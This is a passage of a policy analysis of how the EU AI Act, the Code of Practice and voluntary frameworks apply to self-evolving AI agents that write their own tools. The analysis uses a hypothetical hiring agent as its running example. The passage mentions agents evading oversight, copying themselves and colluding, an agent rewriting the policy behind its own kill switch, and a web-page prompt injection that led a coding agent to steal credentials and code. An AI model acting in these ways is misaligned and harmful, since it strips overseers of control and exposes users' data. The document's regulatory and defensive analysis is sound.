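The Commission could have made a stronger case by citing the parts of the Code closest to self-evolving agents, which its examples leave out. Appendix 1.3.1 also lists capabilities to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" (point 10) and to use tools (point 13). Appendix 1.4 requires every maker that follows the Code to assess the risk of losing control of its model, and self-improvement is one of the possible causes given.

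The Code also requires makers to run lighter tests after release at set trigger points, which may include a change in what the model can access. A maker that sells its own agent must monitor the model as part of that agent. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's AI Office told companies in July 2026 that this monitoring can include analysing how people use a model and how it behaves in use. Such analysis might reveal that a model habitually writes insecure tools for thousands of customers, a pattern no single customer could see.

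If a model contributes to a serious incident, even indirectly, its maker normally has to send a first report within a fixed time of learning about the model's involvement:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

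This layer has two limits. First, following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that only a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and that the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. Second, the systemic-risk rules cover only a few companies and large-scale harm. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting said in July 2025 that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. A systemic risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant effect on the EU market. A leak of applicants' details from one employer's hiring agent would be unlikely to qualify, so protection against it must come from the rules on high-risk systems.

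### Rules for agents outside the high-risk class

Providers of agents that are not high-risk, such as most coding agents, must still comply with the Act's bans and, in many cases, its transparency duties.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a general overview, lists nine banned practices. For agents, the Commission highlights harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. It adds that providers may have to build in safeguards against prohibited practices that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. That could matter for agents that learn from feedback. A sales agent might learn to frighten confused customers because they then buy more, even though no one designed it to do so.

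Other bans could apply to a tool that an agent makes. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces, with limited exceptions. If the hiring agent wrote a program to judge employees' moods from their video calls, the provider's narrow statement of purpose would not make that use lawful.

The newest ban concerns AI that creates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems for which it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and whose provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance through a web interface, may have to follow up reports of misuse. The ban therefore depends on what a system can foreseeably do as well as on its stated purpose. This approach would suit agents that acquire new abilities, but the ban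 applies it to only two kinds of material.

Article 50 sets out the transparency duties. A provider must design an interactive system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide for developers, notes that the Commission's guidance gives agents and chatbots as examples of such systems. AI-generated content must also carry machine-readable marks.

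A tool that an agent makes for itself could break these transparency rules by accident. Suppose the hiring agent's approved email tool adds a line telling applicants that an AI wrote the message. A tool the agent writes only to get messages sent might leave that line out. The disclosure duty would give the provider a reason to check for this, but transparency rules do little about the five hazards. For example, telling applicants that an AI wrote an email doesn't protect their personal details from a leak. For an agent outside the high-risk class, the Act has no general requirement to manage risks, keep logs or monitor the system after release, so the Commission's case is weakest for these agents.

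### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, took effect on 27 July. It confirms the new dates for the high-risk duties, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council said they changed the dates because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities.

| Date | What starts to apply |
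|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material; the marking duty for generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, including recruitment |
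| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). As of December 2026, the bans, the model rules and the transparency duties apply to agents. The Commission's argument relies mostly on the risk management, logging, robustness and monitoring duties, which will not apply to the hiring agent for another year.

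Some agents will have longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. For systems intended for public authorities, it ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

This exemption is hard to apply to an agent that changes itself. Suppose the hiring agent goes on sale in November 2027 and writes a dozen tools the following spring. If "design" means what the provider built, including the ability to make tools, the design has not changed and the agent remains exempt. Under this reading, a provider could sell an agent shortly before the deadline, let it change for years and never have to meet the high-risk duties. If "design" also covers the agent's current tools and memory, the exemption could end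 within weeks. The preamble refers to "any significant change to the design" but does not specify whether only changes made by the provider count.

The Omnibus also redefined safety components to cover AI components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and those whose failure would endanger people or property. The preamble excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance. An agent that helps a driver plan a route would probably not be a safety component, as long as a fault in it couldn't endanger anyone. The Omnibus moves AI in machinery to the EU's separate machinery law, where the Commission must add equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

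### A position the Commission calls preliminary

On its page, the Commission describes its regulatory thinking about agents as "only preliminary at this stage", because developments are recent and fast. The AI Office is monitoring them and will consider strategies for dealing with the risks "if need be". It has also invited bids for technical work on AI safety, including evaluating the safety and security of agents.

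The legal argument still holds despite this caution, because the Commission is confident that the definitions cover agents and leaves open only whether the existing rules will be enough. But the page mostly lists which articles apply, so it gives little help to a company deciding how to log tools that an agent makes or how often to retest an agent with a memory.

The law firm ECIJA reported on the Commission's answer in May 2026, in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*. ("AI brokers" is a mistranslation of "AI agents", and RIA is the Spanish abbreviation for the Act.) On 20 July the Commission published its final guidelines on the transparency duties. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes them as non-binding but intended to shape enforcement, and Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* notes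 that they include wording aimed specifically at agents. The guidelines cover what people must be told, but the harder questions about tools and drift arise under the high-risk duties.

The Commission did not name agents among the topics of its planned 2026 guidelines, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). It did name high-risk classification, incident reporting and responsibilities along the supply chain, and guidelines on any of these could address agents in passing. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The template was originally going to be mandatory, but legislators made it voluntary to give providers more flexibility. If the Commission publishes the guidance on the deadline, the hiring agent's provider will see it three months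 before its monitoring duties begin.

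## The view that the AI Act was built for a different kind of system

Few critics of the AI Act deny that it applies to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues, who make the most detailed case against the Act, accept the Commission's reading of the definitions but argue that the Act is poorly suited to agents. They judge it where it should work best, on agents that are high-risk and run on a model with systemic risk, so that both sets of duties apply. Many agents on sale are not high-risk and are subject to far fewer rules.

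### Three assumptions behind the Act

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act rests on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when its provider releases it, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the law can divide responsibility among companies with distinct roles. A conventional credit-scoring program fits these assumptions reasonably well. It takes the same kinds of facts about each applicant, returns a score, and works the same way unless its provider updates it.

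The hiring agent doesn't fit any of the three assumptions well. Its provider assessed it with three tools, and within months it had a fourth. Its notes on past candidates now affect its rankings, so the bias test done before release didn't cover the agent as it now works. Responsibility for the email helper is unclear because one company's model wrote it inside another company's harness, while doing a job for an employer.

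Gardhouse and colleagues call this kind of law "artifact-centric". The artifact is the model or system that a company builds and sells, and its intended use or capabilities largely determine the duties. But an agent's risks also depend on the tools it can call, the permissions it holds and the setting it works in. Suppose the hiring agent misreads an instruction to tidy up old applications. It will delete them if the employer has let it delete records, but it can't if it can only read the recruitment database. The model, stated purpose and risk class are the same in both cases.

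This gap matters less for high-risk agents than for others, because the provider's risk management should already cover the permissions that customers are likely to grant. Outside that class, the same light duties apply to a coding agent that only reads bug reports and one that can delete a company's live systems, as long as neither has a listed use. California and New York have passed laws that attach duties to the developer instead. Gardhouse and colleagues see this as a way around the problem, but warn that the laws cover only large developers and could miss highly capable agents from smaller companies.

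*Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (Faroldi, 2026), a policy brief from the University of Pavia, makes a similar argument in stronger terms. Faroldi argues that the Act works only for systems with a defined purpose, a limited range of foreseeable misuse and a manageable range of possible harms, and that agents meet none of these conditions. The point about harms is the most relevant to tool creation, because a provider can assess only the risks it has identified, and an agent that writes its own tools can keep adding new risks. Faroldi calls these failures structural, which seems too strong a claim to make about all agents. The hiring agent's provider could state one purpose, block new tools and keep the agent's permissions narrow, and the Act would then fit it fairly well.

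### Judging how well an agent performs

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate why this is hard for agents with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to employees' tastes, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts when employees asked, and lost money over the month. Anthropic later repeated the test with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, however, the same system gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish, and lost more than $1,000.

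Newer models would probably run the machine better. The more lasting lesson for testing is that good results in one office were a poor guide to results in the next.

Accuracy is the weakest of the Act's measures for agents, because it requires a right answer to compare against. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance while balancing efficiency, equity and local priorities. Two careful officials might disagree about the same family without either being wrong. Consistency doesn't help much, because the Act doesn't define it and testers in practice measure how much accuracy or robustness varies over time. Any fault in those measures therefore carries over, and an agent that made the same unfair decision every week would still count as consistent.

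The Act is more flexible here than the criticism suggests. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and has the provider declare which metrics it used. The provider of a housing agent could report how often a panel of experienced caseworkers found the agent's decisions acceptable. The drawback is that the provider chooses how its own system is measured.

Robustness suits agents best, because it concerns whether behaviour stays stable as conditions change. But the Act describes it mostly as resilience to faults and errors, and suggests achieving it through backups and fail-safe plans. Those measures help when a component breaks, but every component was working in the simulated customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds, and a backup with the same memory would have done the same. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, whose effects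 on one another raised margins at drivers' expense. They think the article's wording on interaction with other systems might be broad enough to cover such cases.

They find similar mismatches for misuse, privacy and equity. On misuse, Article 15 lists attacks such as poisoned training data but doesn't name instructions hidden in a web page, like those that led Google's coding agent Antigravity to steal login details and code. The list does include inputs designed to make a model err, which arguably covers them. On privacy, the Act's data rules work best for a dataset that the provider finishes before release, but an agent gathers personal data as it works and may carry it into settings where it doesn't belong. On equity, some deployers must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, but this duty mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and credit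 and insurance uses. A private employer could use the hiring agent without such an assessment.

### Human oversight

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* sets out the Act's rule on human oversight. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

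- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the deployer's oversight duties stop there, so providers must design oversight measures that deployers need not use. This reading is open to dispute, because deployers must also take technical and organisational steps to follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions for the hiring agent say that a recruiter must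 approve every new tool, an employer that switches approval off would seem to breach that duty. Gardhouse and colleagues answer that the duty doesn't clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms.

EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes human involvement as a safeguard against errors such as bias and misclassification, and notes that people may not know that an automated system is making decisions about them. If the hiring agent ranks an applicant last because of a faulty note, the applicant has little chance of finding out, but a recruiter might notice the error.

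The most obvious form of oversight, having a person check each step, largely defeats the purpose of an agent. Suppose the hiring agent takes 200 steps to fill a vacancy and a recruiter spends 30 seconds on each. The review takes an hour and 40 minutes, which is much of the time the employer bought the agent to save. A recruiter who has approved 150 harmless steps will probably not look closely at the next one. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which takes the auditor's perspective, also concludes that people cannot meaningfully oversee each decision when an agent works at machine speed. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, reports from its work with companies that agents act and change far faster than current governance processes can review, and it suggests releasing capabilities in stages.

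Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve every step, though. A provider could let the agent read and rank freely but hold certain actions for approval, such as rejecting a candidate or storing a new tool. It is usually hard to decide in advance which actions matter, since an agent may find a harmful route that nobody listed. Tool creation is easier to catch than most actions, because the harness can hold any new executable file for review without anyone predicting what it will do. Such a rule would have caught the email helper before its first use outside the test environment, but not the notes that led the agent to repeat recruiters' biases, because each note looks harmless by itself.

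Stopping an agent is also harder than the article implies. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic kill switch works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it, and that returning to a safe state requires such a state to exist. If the hiring agent has already emailed rejections to half the applicants when a recruiter stops it, stopping it does not undo those emails. For an agent that changes, the safe state must also include its memory and tools, because restarting the hiring agent with the same notes and email helper would bring the problem back. A provider could keep dated copies of everything the agent stores so that the deployer can restore an earlier version. Training can also reward an agent for evading oversight, so good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence than it appears.

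Even a well-designed control depends on the person using it. In a book chapter summarised by Leiden University (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink examines what makes oversight under Article 14 effective. Fink considers the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment, and cautions against assuming that a human in the loop makes decisions safer or fairer. According to HumanXAI (2026), Fink's reasons include people's cognitive limits and automation bias. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets a more formal test, under which an overseer is effective only if they have sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, among other conditions.

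The recruiter overseeing the hiring agent could easily fail these tests. They may have full authority to reject a ranking, but know nothing of the email helper and have 40 other vacancies to fill. If applicants' details leak through the helper, the recruiter named in the oversight plan may be blamed for something they had no real power to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Act offers some protection by requiring employers to name overseers who have the necessary authority and training, but it has no equivalent rule on workload.

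### What regulators can see and do

Regulators learn about AI systems largely from documents that companies prepare before release. The provider of a high-risk system registers it in an EU database before selling it. The maker of a model with systemic risk notifies the AI Office when it expects the model to cross the threshold. Under the Code of Practice, it also sends a safety framework and a report on each model. Companies must update their risk assessments and technical documents, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that periodic reports will generally satisfy this duty. A report on the hiring agent that was accurate when written could therefore omit every tool the agent has made since.

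Authorities have strong powers to investigate. They can demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without notice, examine source code under certain conditions and have a product taken off the market. Whistleblowers, public complaints and alerts from a panel of scientists can prompt them to act. But if an agent changes, inspectors would learn little from the provider's source code about the memory and tools that each customer's copy has built up. They would need to know that these existed and ask for them as well. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific duty on providers of high-risk systems to report the results.

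Enforcement is also split between national market surveillance authorities, which already police product safety and generally supervise high-risk systems, and the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus added an exception that lets the AI Office supervise both the model and the system when one company makes both. A model maker that sells its own agent therefore has a single main supervisor, although the AI Office still needs national authorities for coercive measures on their territory.

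This exception doesn't cover the hiring agent, because its provider uses another firm's model. If copies of the agent across Europe began writing tools with the same security flaw, a national authority could order the provider to fix the harness. But the cause might lie in the model, which only the AI Office can investigate. The authority and the AI Office would have to share evidence quickly, and the damage would grow if the agents kept writing tools in the meantime. The Act gives individuals no right to sue, though they can sue under other EU laws.

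All of this takes people who understand agents. In late 2025 the AI Office reportedly had 125 staff, close to its target of 140, but they covered six units, including one for robotics and one for socially beneficial uses of AI. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice proposed 100 people for the safety unit alone and 200 for implementing the Act. METR, a private evaluator that concentrates on the risks of the most advanced agents, has 30. Gardhouse and colleagues see pay as a major reason why the AI Office struggles to recruit:

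| Employer | Base pay for technical specialists (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | 241,000–422,000, with some roles above 724,000 |

These figures make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because EU staff receive allowances and pay an EU tax instead of national income tax. The comparison with METR's headcount is also inexact, since a regulator can check a company's tests without repeating them all and can hire outside evaluators, as the AI Office has begun to do. Still, the British institute is a public body with a similar need for experts, and its lowest salary is above the AI Office's highest. It also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the Act does not make clear how the AI Office will get the computing power to test advanced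 models.

### The Future Society and ACM Europe

The Future Society's 2025 report, on which Gardhouse and colleagues build, is more constructive. Presenting it in April 2025, Staes-Polet described safety work shared among all the companies in the chain. The model maker maps the broad ways a risk could arise, others work through more specific scenarios, and the deployer may only have to fill in a form. Staes-Polet put particular responsibility on model makers because they have the most money and expertise. But they are also the furthest from any individual agent and are unlikely to know which tools it has written for one employer.

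In October 2025, a European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, made a stronger call for new law. In *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI*, Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) write that the Act "only partially addresses" the risks of agents that can evolve unpredictably and operate beyond meaningful human control. They want lawmakers to replace static, product-focused regulation with "a dynamic governance regime". ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025) says that this should include amending the Act, and that controls become necessary while a system is operating.

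The brief is more relevant to self-evolving agents than most of the criticism, since it counts "adaptive learning" among the traits that make agentic AI unique. But it also lists much broader harms, including job losses, emotional dependence on AI companions and heavy resource use. A product safety law could do little about most of these, even if it suited agents perfectly.

Jun Pang, who co-wrote the brief, calls the current rules fundamentally static in the University of Luxembourg's *Agentic AI* (2026), arguing that they assume a system's behaviour can be understood and managed once the system is approved. That isn't quite accurate, because the provider of a high-risk system has duties for as long as the system lasts, and most such systems never go to a regulator for approval because their providers assess them. Pang's call for ongoing supervision is better supported, since the Act requires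 the provider to keep monitoring the agent but doesn't require any public authority to do so.

### Criticisms that apply to every agent

Much of the critics' case also applies to agents that don't create tools or change over time. An agent with fixed tools and no memory could still send emails that can't be unsent, work too fast for a person to follow, or obey hidden instructions in a web page. Its tasks might still have no right answer, and the AI Office would have no more staff to supervise it than it does now.

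Fewer of the criticisms depend on the system changing. These are that assessments and reports go out of date, that the data rules are written for a finished dataset, and that Article 15's specific rule on systems that keep learning covers only biased feedback. These criticisms apply directly to the hiring agent's notes, its email helper and its promotion advice. The provider's duties throughout the system's life partly answer them, because the provider must notice when an assessment no longer holds. But those duties don't specify how much change makes a new assessment necessary.

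Some critics also make the Act sound weaker than it is. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, a review of 116 papers, Chu (2026) describes the Act's articles on general-purpose models as focusing on training data and copyright. This fairly describes some duties that all makers of such models share, but it omits Article 55, which contains the risk-management duties for models with systemic risk and requires their makers to protect them from theft. Gardhouse and Oueslati make a similar mistake in their short article, where they write that only model providers must address misuse. Article 9 also requires the provider of a high-risk agent to assess foreseeable misuse, as they acknowledge in their longer paper with Kolt.

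The dispute over systemic risk is more evenly balanced. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the Act defines the term too narrowly and so overlooks harm from interactions between agents and discrimination at scale. The Code of Practice partly answers the objection about interactions. It lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that model makers must evaluate, as Nugteren notes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Discrimination is a more serious gap. If thousands of employers used hiring agents built on the same model, one bias could shut the same people out of jobs across Europe. The model's maker might have no duty to look for that bias, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older models can discriminate too.

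Nannini and colleagues take a position between the Commission and its critics. They find that the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle, but that applying it to agents takes dedicated analysis. Gardhouse and Oueslati want much of that analysis to come from technical standards for high-risk systems and guidance from the AI Office. The standards would cover how to oversee an autonomous agent, manage data it collects continuously, and measure performance on open-ended tasks. The guidance would specify which agents model makers must foresee, what counts as an adequate plan against loss of control, and who must deal with risks that arise only between agents.

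Unlike ACM's amendments, neither step requires Parliament to reopen the Act. The AI Office's guidance is more urgent because the model makers' duties already apply. The standards matter more to the hiring agent's provider, which has until December 2027 to comply and will need time to rebuild its product to meet them.

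## The view that voluntary frameworks can supply what the law leaves out

Governments and standards bodies also publish voluntary guidance on AI. Supporters argue that it suits agents better than law in some respects because it can be revised quickly, applies to whatever an organisation is running at the time, and can give cautious companies the confidence to use agents at all.

### The case for guidance

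Singapore is the best example of how quickly voluntary guidance can be updated. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 22 January 2026. By 20 May it had heard from more than 60 companies and published version 1.5 of the framework, which it calls a "living document". The EU's Digital Omnibus took eight months to go from proposal to law, and it mainly postponed duties. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that testing methods change so fast, and depend so much on how a system works, that detailed legal rules on them would be fragile and soon out of date.

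Guidance isn't always updated quickly, though. The NIST AI RMF dates from January 2023, and according to Dhiman, NIST is still revising that first version. NIST did add a supplement on generative AI in July 2024, with twelve areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. US bank regulators kept their guidance on models for fifteen years before replacing it in 2026.

A better argument is that voluntary guidance can apply to more systems than the law does. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, whatever each system's stated purpose. A company that included its coding agents in that management system would have to assess their risks, and an agent that wrote a new tool would still be covered. This is a real advantage over the AI Act, which requires little of agents outside the high-risk class.

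Supporters also expect guidance to increase the use of agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns of "stunted adoption" if people can't trust agents or connect them to one another. Singapore's framework gives the example of Dayos, which sells business automation software. Before putting an agent in charge of its own IT requests, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

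The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. A reviewer checks a sample of the automatic decisions every two weeks. The switch took 45 days and saves Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees, but these figures don't measure how often the agent makes mistakes.

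A company could score the tools an agent makes in the same way. It might let the agent keep a tool that only reads an unusual file format, but require approval for one that sends email.

### Applying the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Neither of the two general frameworks has a rule for tools that agents make, but their general provisions still apply to the hiring agent's email helper and to the drift in the agent's rankings caused by its notes on past candidates.

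The NIST framework divides its four functions into numbered subcategories, each of which describes an outcome for the organisation to achieve. An organisation that took them seriously would do roughly the following:

| Function and subcategories | The email helper | The notes on past candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6: keep an inventory of AI systems | Record that the agent can write tools, and who is responsible for them | Record that the agent has a memory, and who may edit it |
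| Map 4.2: identify controls for the system's parts | Decide what a new tool may connect to and how to log it | Decide what the agent may store about applicants |
| Measure 2.4, 2.7 and 2.11: monitor behaviour in use; test security and fairness | Scan the helper for flaws and watch outgoing messages | Repeat the bias test at set intervals |
| Manage 2.4 and 4.1: be able to switch a system off; plan for monitoring and change | Disable the helper and return to the approved email tool | Delete the notes or restore an earlier copy |

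Map is the weak point for tools that an agent makes itself. Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring the parts of a system that the organisation identified under Map, but that list couldn't have included the email helper, which didn't exist yet. Measure 3.1 partly fills this gap by calling for ways to track unanticipated and emerging risks. In practice, the organisation would have to map the agent again at intervals or have the harness report every new executable file.

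ISO/IEC 42001 has clearer triggers. Clause 6.1 requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI. Dhiman explains that the organisation must also assess the AI's impact on people where that could be serious, such as on job applicants. Clause 8 requires it to repeat these assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes arise. Clause 9 covers monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and Clause 10 requires the organisation to fix problems and their causes. An annex lists 38 controls, including event logs and monitoring during operation.

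For the email helper, the outcome depends on whether the organisation considers a new tool a significant change. A careful provider would decide this in advance, for example by requiring a new risk assessment for any tool that can send data outside the company. Without such a rule, the organisation might treat the helper as a minor technical detail or not notice it at all.

Drift is harder to catch this way, because no single note about a candidate is a significant change, so the planned intervals are more useful. A monthly bias test could compare the agent's current rankings with those at release, and if older applicants now ranked lower, Clause 10 would require the organisation to find out why. Another annex lists model drift as a source of risk. The term usually means that a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, so an organisation that monitored only the model might overlook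 drift from an agent's memory.

### Guidance written for agents

NIST began work specifically on agents in early 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source agent protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST promised that research, guidelines and other results would follow over the next few months, so the announcement gave companies nothing to comply with.

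CAISI also asked companies and researchers for information on securing agents, with a deadline of 9 March. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the topics included threats from tool use, human supervision, testing, change management, and ways to log and monitor what agents do. These topics are relevant to both self-made tools and drift, but CAISI was only collecting views.

NIST's cybersecurity centre separately consulted on how to identify agents and limit what they are authorised to do. This may turn out to be the most useful work for tools that agents make, because a tool normally can't do more than the account it runs under. If the hiring agent's account had been allowed to send messages only through the approved email service, the helper would have failed the first time the agent tried it.

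Singapore's framework is more developed and deals directly with change after release. IMDA recommends that organisations release agents gradually, then monitor and test them continuously. Version 1.5 added advice on managing changes so that a small one doesn't have an outsized effect in a complex system. It also warns that an agent with access to sensitive data is riskier if it has a lasting memory.

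The framework defines an agent's "action-space" as the range of actions it can take, which depends on the tools it may use and its permissions for them. This describes the hiring agent well at release. When the agent then writes the email helper, its action-space grows without anyone's permission, so an organisation would need to reassess the action-space whenever the agent wrote a tool. In the framework's example, the software agent with the most autonomy and the largest action-space can write code, run tests and deploy the results. Such an agent is also well placed to make tools, and an organisation following the framework would at least treat it as a higher risk.

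IMDA has also applied the framework to OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform behind the Matplotlib incident. It warns about skills from outside sources and attackers who plant false memories. It advises companies to build human approval into the system where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions. The earlier experiments support this advice, since safety reminders worked well on some models and hardly at all on others. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

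UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a profile in February 2026 that extends the NIST framework to agents. Five of its six authors had earlier helped write a similar profile for general-purpose models, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The agent profile covers risks such as agents undermining oversight, copying themselves or colluding with one another. These are more extreme than an agent writing an email helper, but an organisation prepared for them would probably be prepared for that too.

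Commentators disagree about how much the Berkeley profile adds. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) calls it a significant departure from frameworks designed for static models. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that the risks are real but argues that the profile still relies on an approach designed for single models and that its controls "assume away" the problem they are meant to solve.

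The title of the Stanford piece suggests that a kill switch is not much use if the agent can rewrite the policy that triggers it. An organisation can address this by keeping the switch, the logs and the permission checks where the agent can't edit them. That is practical for the hiring agent, which only adds tools and notes. It is harder for an agent that improves by rewriting its own harness, because someone has to decide which parts of the harness the agent must not change.

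### What voluntary frameworks lack

The most obvious weakness of these frameworks is that nobody has to follow them. A company that already worries about its agents will probably find the frameworks useful, but a careless one can ignore them. Outside pressure gives careless companies some reason to adopt them. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what large customers require of their suppliers. The provider of a hiring agent might therefore adopt a NIST framework to win a contract.

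Lawmakers can also reward companies for following voluntary frameworks. Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. But Dhiman reports that Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so companies can't rely on such rewards lasting.

A company that says it follows the NIST framework is vouching for itself, because NIST doesn't certify anyone. A customer can ask to see the risk assessments and test results, but a job applicant usually can't.

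The NIST framework doesn't set a pass mark either. Measure 2.1 calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools, but as El Filali and Bedar point out, the framework by design doesn't prescribe how much evaluation is enough. Two employers could each have a documented metric, but one might investigate if the share of older applicants on its shortlists fell by two percentage points, and the other only if it fell by twenty. The AI Act's accuracy rule has the same weakness, but under the Act a regulator can challenge the provider's choice.

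Under ISO/IEC 42001, outside auditors certify the organisation's management system, not the agent. An auditor visiting the hiring agent's provider could check that it had a procedure for reviewing new tools and look at a sample of past reviews. By the next yearly visit, an agent in daily use could have written thousands of new code files. The certificate would be evidence that the provider had a procedure for reviewing those files, but not that anyone had reviewed them.

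### How US bank regulators left agents out of their guidance

Banking is a good test of flexible guidance because bank supervisors have inspectors and legal powers. US banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to detect fraud. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risks of these models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017.

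On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance applies to conventional statistical models and to AI, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, repeats that explanation without adding to it. The agencies gave fuller reasons for replacing SR 11-7 as a whole. They cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and wanted an approach that banks could fit to their size and risks. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

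Much of SR 26-2 would have suited a changing agent well. According to the Federal Reserve, sound practice for a model includes:

- starting with a clear statement of its purpose;
- validating it, normally before first use, and setting later checks partly by how often and how much it changes;
- considering further analysis before using it for something new;
- monitoring whether it still performs as expected;
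- having independent experts challenge it, with enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

For example, if a bank's lending agent began to suggest credit limits as well as approve loans, the third practice would prompt someone to examine the new use. The exclusion also creates an odd boundary, because the guidance covers a conventional credit-scoring model but apparently not an agent that reads the score and decides what to do about it.

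The footnote adds that banks should use their own risk management and governance practices to set controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Supervisors can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices, and lending and consumer protection laws apply whether a person or an agent makes the decision.

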